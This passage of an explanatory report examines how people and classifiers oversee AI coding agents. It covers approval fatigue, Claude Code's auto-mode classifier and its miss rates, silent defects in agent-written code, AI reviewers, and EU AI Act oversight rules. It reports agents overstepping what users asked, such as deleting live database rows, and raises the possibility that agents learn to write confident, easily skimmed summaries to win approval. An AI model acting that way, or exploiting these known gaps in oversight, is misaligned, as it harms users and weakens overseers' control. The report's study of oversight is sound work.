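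The human check added so little partly because people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught 6, a shortfall that is unlikely to be due to chance if the 1,053 trials were independent. The Detroit line-up had a similar weakness.

Better overseers could still improve detection. One who caught half of those 116 commands would raise it by 5.5 percentage points, about ten times as much as the testers did.

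About 17 percent of testers caught the planted command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, and the prevalence effect probably adds to it. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

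### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it gains if agents can work for hours without stopping to ask for approval. The paid testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose and would have known which files mattered. Still, real programmers would have to be about six and a half times as good as the testers to match the classifier.

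The study's results cover only misses, so a classifier or tester that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier account gives some data on wrongful blocks. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, so it did not get its high score by refusing most requests.

Choosing clearly dangerous commands probably favoured the classifier. In the earlier account, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version on deliberately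 ambiguous tasks and found higher miss rates.

Anthropic is more modest in that account than in its August announcement. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, which the August study suggests few people do. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

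Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. The comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

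But users choose their mode, and someone about to change a live database has good reason to choose manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for such work. The manual sessions may therefore have been riskier. The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session, which Anthropic does not report. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6 of the manual sessions and 7 of the auto-mode sessions.

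Independent surveys support the finding that people approve many requests without reading them closely. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skim them, and 21 percent approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. "So after that, I stopped caring," one interviewee said of seeing similar requests repeatedly.

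Even programmers who review code carefully often approve an agent's actions without a close look. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70 percent against 43 percent). Wu and colleagues still found this difference after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

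### How rarity and stakes affect detection

People stop a much larger share of an agent's unauthorized actions when there are more of them to catch. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 60 percent of these unauthorized actions.

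The prevalence effect probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6 percent, since more than a third of the actions in Yan's test deserved a second look. The tasks also differed. Yan counted any unrequested action as a failure to stay within the task, but a reasonable person might welcome some of them. For example, nearly nine in ten participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the share of unrequested actions they approved from 40 percent to about 32 percent. Some of these approvals were therefore deliberate, whereas it is hard to imagine why anyone would knowingly approve the commands in Anthropic's study.

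### Experienced users who interrupt

An earlier Anthropic study of agent autonomy suggests another reason for high approval rates. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.) On this reading, experienced users supervise by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than by approving each step.

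Wu and colleagues' survey offers some support, since 57 percent of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But The Decoder concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which independently collected real sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, closer to Anthropic's figure for beginners than for experienced users.

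Like an approval rate, an interruption rate does not show how many dangerous actions people noticed. Most reasons developers give for intervening concern the direction of the work, as they do for plans. Interrupting works well for stopping an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but a quick deletion is over before anyone can react. Interrupting also requires the programmer to watch a mostly reliable machine, which people do badly.

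Both explanations are probably true of some users. Approval fatigue better explains why detection was so much lower late in the testers' sessions. A change of strategy doesn't easily explain this unless the testers had concluded that nothing in the test environment could do any harm.

### Handing routine checks to a classifier

Anthropic responded by no longer asking programmers to approve most actions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's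 explanations, so a fluent justification can't sway it as it might a person.

The classifier runs two checks. The first, a quick one, blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests and missed 6.6 percent of the 52 unwanted ones. The second, slower check reviews whatever the first has blocked. With both checks, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent. For a programmer whose agent takes 200 harmless actions a day, the second check reduces false alarms from 17 to about one. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange, presumably because users who are needlessly interrupted 17 times a day might switch the classifier off.

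A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

A classifier could also make human review easier by choosing which actions people see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the classifier catches 89 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the rest. It would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 49, roughly one in five would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. The risk score in the Swedish trial similarly concentrated cancers in a small share of the mammograms.

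Yan's experiment is a reason for caution about this plan, because people who reviewed fewer requests did not judge them better. For 44 participants, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to them, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The participants still approved 46 percent of those 7, about the same share as people who were asked about every action. In the example, the reviewer would also never see one of the 10 dangerous actions.

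Users may also not know which actions a machine has approved for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in mid-2026. In Anthropic's Claude, actions set to "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead without a prompt because a model had reviewed them instead. (The test did not cover Claude Code's auto mode.) Creating an email draft is harmless, but a user who expects a prompt before every such action will assume that nothing has happened when none appears. The students in Skitka's study made the same kind of error when their aid gave no alert.

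Bainbridge's objection to automation also applies here. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves, but auto mode gives them less practice at reviewing. The loss may be small, because clicking through hundreds of harmless requests does not seem to have been good practice.

### Designing around the overseer's attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should give overseers' needs the same weight as agents' capability. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agent on them, so that tired users teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to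 skim. This would resemble what happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on the judgements of hurried raters.

Some of the remedies in the paper change what the overseer sees. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, or ask the user to write down a decision before showing its own recommendation. Others change the job, through breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent gets approval. That is hard to arrange for a programmer working alone, who wants the task finished and lacks the motive to find errors that leads opposing lawyers to catch invented citations.

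There is experimental support for changing what prompts show. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name that contained the underlying invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

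| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with one sentence stating the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and volunteers would probably miss a larger share if unsafe requests were as rare as they are in ordinary work.

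Better prompts also take twice as long to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take a programmer almost two hours a day, while ten would take less than six minutes. Informative prompts are practical only if something else removes most of the routine ones, so the two responses work better together. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies.

Asking users to write their own rules is a less promising way to cut the number of approval requests. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants could decide in advance whether the assistant should always do things such as spend money or delete files, never do them, or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, and stopped fewer of these actions overall than people who had no rules. Writing rules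 may have made them feel already protected.

Programmers seem to want fewer but better-timed questions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Of the developers Wu and colleagues studied, 65 percent wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that people would use such questions well, at least to correct the direction of the work.

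Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage from its remaining errors, whether or not anyone notices them. Claude Code can run commands in a *sandbox*, which restricts the files and networks they can reach. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need wider access can't run in it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, so that users can focus on those that can't.

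Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that their remedies work. Their position paper relies mostly on research on other kinds of automation.

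Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors, or "canaries", among an agent's real requests and count how many the overseers catch. This would help to test their other proposals. It would measure attention on people's own projects, which Anthropic's study could not do, and would give overseers errors to find more often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but programmers who did no better than Anthropic's testers would miss 86 of every 100.

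## Programmers reviewing an AI agent's finished code

Even if every command an agent runs is harmless, the code it delivers can be wrong. Programmers have more time to catch these errors, because the code does nothing until someone puts it into use. They can read the code, run it and question the agent. Most teams also have *tests*, small programs that run the code on an example and compare the result with the right answer. An error that passes all the checks provided is a *silent defect*. Nothing draws attention to it, so programmers have to suspect a problem before they can look for it.

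In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how people search for silent defects and where the search breaks down. In their experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each person received two correct functions, two with a silent defect, and two with an obvious error that made them fail the built-in checks. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions, but the code had to pass the checks before they could move on. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

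### How a test can reveal nothing

In one task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds as well. With some made-up amounts, three tests of this code would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
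| A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The test with the cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but the code passes because it handles cancellations correctly. Someone who ran only the first two tests would know no more about refunds than someone who ran none, despite the extra work.

The billing defect was still the easiest of the six, and 9 of the 12 people given it fixed it. The hardest, which only 1 person in 12 fixed, was in a function that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The function also merged classes that ran back to back, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than".

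### Where the checking failed

The tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw their results from the first round before starting the second. The researchers have usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the built-in checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
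| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Two of the 28 fixes came by other routes, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

That leaves 43 failures. In 6 of them, the participant relied on the built-in checks alone. In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect. In another 5, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, and in 4 the participant saw the defect but failed to fix it. So in about two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. Telling people to check more would probably do little, since they already did extra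 checks in 92 percent of the tasks.

### Confidence, effort and skill

Participants rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and they chose 4 or 5 in 79 percent of the failures. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Their confidence was therefore almost useless for identifying faulty code.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least for comparing one person's tasks. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, and fixing it takes time, so neither difference proves that extra effort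 helped them find it.

Employers could not easily judge the quality of a review by monitoring the reviewer. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye tracking nor heart measurements reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones.

Programming skill predicted success at fixing the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice in delegating work did not seem to teach people how to check it. If heavy use of agents erodes programmers' skills, it would also weaken their ability to review code.

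The fix rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but they were better at recognising a defect when the evidence exposed it. Their confidence hardly changed. One of them said that failing a task in the first round had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work rarely get such a clear hint. In addition, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and the prevalence effect suggests that detection would be lower where defects are rarer. On the other hand, some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

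### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, some AI users said that an obvious failure had made them start checking again. The experiment gave this some support. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came straight after code that had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. This fits the complacency experiments, in which people soon stopped watching a routine that behaved consistently.

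However, the 9 percent comes from only six participants, and it is lower than fading caution can explain. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure made them only temporarily more careful, their success rate should have returned to about that level. Dissanayake and colleagues also report a 40 percent success rate for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which makes 14 fixes, one more than the total for the two groups. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent. The difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers rightly call the result suggestive.

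### Shortcuts in daily work

Professional developers rely on much the same evidence as the participants did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. They reviewed the result afterwards, and many used one or more of four shortcuts:

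- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

A silent defect can get past all four shortcuts. A plan may state that a function subtracts refunds when the code ignores them, and the tests may not include a refund. Skimming is more likely to reveal a missing file than a single wrong comparison sign. The last shortcut is the riskiest because developers relax the check where they are least able to spot an error. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a language they had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

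Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the amount of code supports that view. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. Each correction adds to the work, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, and the developer then has to review the code again. Some developers in the interviews still read all the code, especially when it had to fit into a larger system.

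Reading AI-written code carefully seems to help programmers catch hidden bugs. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and those who read the code more carefully reported accepting hidden bugs less often. Only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Ninety-nine percent had accepted code with hidden bugs at least once, but most programmers could probably say the same of code written by colleagues.

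Checking also tires people. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared several kinds of AI assistant with no assistant. With AI, people worked faster, made fewer errors and had a lower workload. But the researchers built an index of *verification load* from signs such as failed runs, pauses, rewriting and switching back and forth, and this load partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from task to task. The study covered little more than a single session, so it cannot show what happens over months.

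People may not notice when AI assistance adds to their mental load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that it increased the mental load of understanding code, whatever the code's length or the programmer's experience. This is probably because participants had to compare the AI's explanation with the code as well as read the code. Fan's participants also had to produce code, so an assistant could save them work that people who only had to understand code did not have.

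### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-written.

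Human review did not keep pace:

| | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of changes per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. It is very unlikely that nearly all the additional changes needed no comment. A silent approval does not prove carelessness, though, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

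Evidence on how often people review AI-written changes in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in its sample closed without explicit review.

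### What reversals can reveal

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise at the company, despite the lighter review. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would have undone many more changes if agents had been delivering code that crashed as soon as customers used it.

Silent defects are much less likely to show up in this figure. Let *d* be the share of changes that contain a defect, *n* the share of those defects that someone notices and traces to the change, and *u* the share of traced defects that developers undo instead of repairing. The share of changes that developers reverse because of a defect is then

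$$r = d \times n \times u$$

Suppose 4 percent of changes are defective, and developers trace half of the defects and undo half of those. They then reverse 1 percent of all changes. If the defect rate doubles to 8 percent but the defects are subtler, developers might trace only a quarter of them. If they again undo half of those, they still reverse 1 percent of changes. The reversal rate would also stay the same if agents made repairs so quick that developers rarely undid anything. A function that ignores refunds might run for months before a customer complained, and by then other code might depend on it.

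Rapid growth in the number of changes can also hide a rise in the share that are reversed. The company's figure compares a month's reversals with that month's changes, but many of those reversals undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes.

The figures for bug fixes are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that, with the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The data don't show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within a week of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to start a bug fix in the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to start a new feature, so these developers seem to have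 been busier in general. The test is rough because it leaves out repairs by colleagues and any defect that took longer than two weeks to surface.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software with AI but worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code went live. Companies would learn more about what their reviewers miss from customer complaints and outages, or from planting known defects in the changes they review.

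### Tests the agent did not write

In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants fixed 28 defects across 71 tasks. If they had tested a relevant risk in every task, and had done as well as in the 40 tasks where they did test one, they would have fixed about 46. If they had instead recognised and fixed every defect that their own evidence exposed, they would have fixed 37. The first estimate is probably too high, because people who thought of a relevant test may have been better programmers. Even so, supplying the right test looks more promising than helping people interpret the tests they already run.

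One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, but such tests can repeat the mistakes in the code. If the code mixes up refunds and cancellations, the agent's tests will probably check for the same wrong total. A person or another model that has not seen the code should write independent tests from the written requirements.

There is good evidence that additional tests find defects that existing ones miss. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, agents fix real problems in open-source software, and a set of tests decides whether they succeeded. Another research group wrote stronger tests for the same problems, partly with a language model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that these tests rejected 18.6 percent of the fixes that had passed the original ones. But when Shen's group examined 60 of the rejected fixes,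 it judged 8 to be correct, mostly because the test required a detail that nobody had asked for. The stronger tests were also based on the official solution to each problem, and no such solution exists when an agent writes something new.

Someone also has to judge whether the tests are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are short statements of what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

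If 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong, programmers with these rates would throw out about 5 of the wrong ones and 23 of the 90 right ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10 to 7 percent. Reviewing the agent's tests instead of its code is therefore not a safe way to save effort, although it may feel easier. In a user study in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who had tests to work with said that evaluating AI-written code was less demanding.

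### Saying what the checks left out

Dissanayake's participants had been warned that the checks were incomplete, but many still did only generic checking. The pilots and students in the automation-bias experiments also ignored general warnings. A specific warning, such as "no test includes a refund", might work better because the programmer would know what to try next. One participant noticed without help that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tested that requirement, and found that the code failed.

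Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight untested requirements. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents present evidence suited to the task, such as a summary of how a data-processing program handled missing values. Neither paper tests its proposal, and there seems to be no experiment on whether such information helps people find silent defects. An agent that has overlooked a requirement may also leave it off a list of untested requirements, so the list should start from the original request.

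### Smaller changes

Developers told Dhanorkar's group that they split work into small tasks partly because the results were easier to review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said that when AI had written much of a change, they paid more attention to whether it was unnecessarily large or complex. Small changes are sensible, but the only evidence that they help people catch an agent's defects is what developers say. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes were getting larger.

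Reviewing code in small pieces is also unlikely to be enough on its own. Each task in *Looks Fine to Me* involved a single function, and participants still failed to fix 61 percent of the silent defects. A short function takes less time to read, but the reader still has to work out which case to try. Splitting the work can also hide a defect that arises only when parts of a program interact.

### A second AI reviewer

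An AI reviewer does not get tired and can examine every change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewer found 80 percent of the bugs that people had caught before a change went into the main code, and 64 percent of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure matters more here because human review had not stopped those bugs. AI reviewers did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the program. The test could include only bugs that somebody had eventually found.

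Shen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes that had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. By the researchers' corrected labels, 55 of the fixes were wrong. The models accepted between 45 and 78 percent of these, depending on the model and its effort setting, and accepted fewer at higher effort. Across all settings, they rejected about 9 percent of the correct fixes.

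Even the weaker of these two results could justify using an AI reviewer. In the software project Shen's group used, roughly one fix in six was wrong by the stronger tests. At that rate, a reviewer that accepted 45 percent of the wrong fixes and rejected 9 percent of the correct ones would reduce the share of wrong fixes from 17 percent before review to 9 percent among those it accepted. A review by the most expensive model cost about nine cents on average. The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked. Two of the three researchers in Shen's group work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review.

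An AI reviewer needs information about what the code is supposed to do. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on how much the code itself revealed about the rule it broke. One bug calculated part of an insurance premium as if every year had 365 days. The arithmetic looks correct to anyone who does not know that the insurer counts actual days.

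Programmers may also treat a clean AI review as one more passed check. The readers in the British mammography experiment found fewer cancers when the AI had not marked them, and programmers could similarly miss defects that an AI review had not flagged, though none of these studies measured this. At He and colleagues' company, AI review expanded as human review shrank, and towards the end the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. If the AI misses a silent defect in one of those changes, no human reviewer is there to catch it.

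## European law that requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires *high-risk* AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. An employer in the EU that uses AI to rank job applicants will have less choice about human oversight than the software company that was free to start approving some changes after only an AI review.

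These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So nobody can judge the rule by its results yet, but there is good evidence on the assumptions behind it.

### What the law asks, and of whom

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do five things:

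- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For example, the maker of a hiring tool must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the employer to carry out. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

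Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for border control, migration and asylum, and for police work, where false matches have led to wrongful arrests.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that if an automated score largely determines a lender's decision, the scoring itself counts as an automated decision, even if someone at the lender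 could decide otherwise.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This seems right, because the Act concerns what overseers are able to do, while the court asked what had determined the outcome. But they warn that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made a decision.

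### A psychological bias in a legal text

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it names only automation bias, because people also show *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider that makes overseers suspicious enough to avoid automation bias may lead them to reject good advice.

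Their second objection is about who must make overseers aware of automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, tiredness and how the organisation holds people to account, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty, though the article does not mention automation bias.

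Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning in the manual, because the article requires *effective* oversight. Their interpretation is better, but it is hard to enforce. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, since a careful person can also make a mistake, and it may be unclear whether the decision was bad at all.

They illustrate this with a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. This misses the target, but a tool that gave every applicant the same 35 percent chance would still pick fewer women than men about 41 percent of the time. An overseer might therefore let the result stand because of bias towards the machine or because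 they understood the statistics.

The Act also lets providers decide for themselves that some systems for the listed uses pose no significant risk, for instance because they only support a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias can give such a system much more influence than its provider intended. Article 14 would not apply to the system, so the law would offer no protection from the bias if the provider had wrongly assumed there was none.

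### Overseers without power

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its report *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) examines several common assumptions about oversight. A system may not hand unusual cases over to a person as expected, because it may not recognise them as unusual or may have no mechanism for handing over. Overseers may also be less free to disagree than assumed, because they may lack the expertise to challenge the system or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

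The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change the algorithm, a problem that awareness of automation bias would not have solved.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green made the broader criticism that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can answer objections to a bad system by pointing to the person who reviews its output. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review.

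Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations can also shift responsibility for failures onto overseers who had no real means of preventing them. A doctor who has 20 seconds per case and a target to meet is in this position, even if the screen has an override button.

### The case for keeping a person

These objections to nominal oversight are strong, but they do not show that people should have no role. A person can answer for a decision, explain it to the people it affects and change it. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, and notes that the Court of Justice linked fairness to human intervention in SCHUFA and in a case on airline passenger data. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want a person to hear their reasons, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

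An overseer may also have information that the system lacks. The EDPS imagines a welfare system that receives income records that contradict an applicant's declaration. A caseworker could phone the applicant and learn that an employer had reported the wrong month. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives real examples of successful oversight, including child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

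Reviewing decisions that people contest is probably a better use of human judgement than watching every output. Applicants know their own circumstances and have a reason to look for errors, so errors should be much more common among the decisions they contest than among all outputs. The rarity of errors would then be less of a problem for the reviewer. But this only helps people who know that a system was involved and have time to complain.

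### Comparing teams with the better partner

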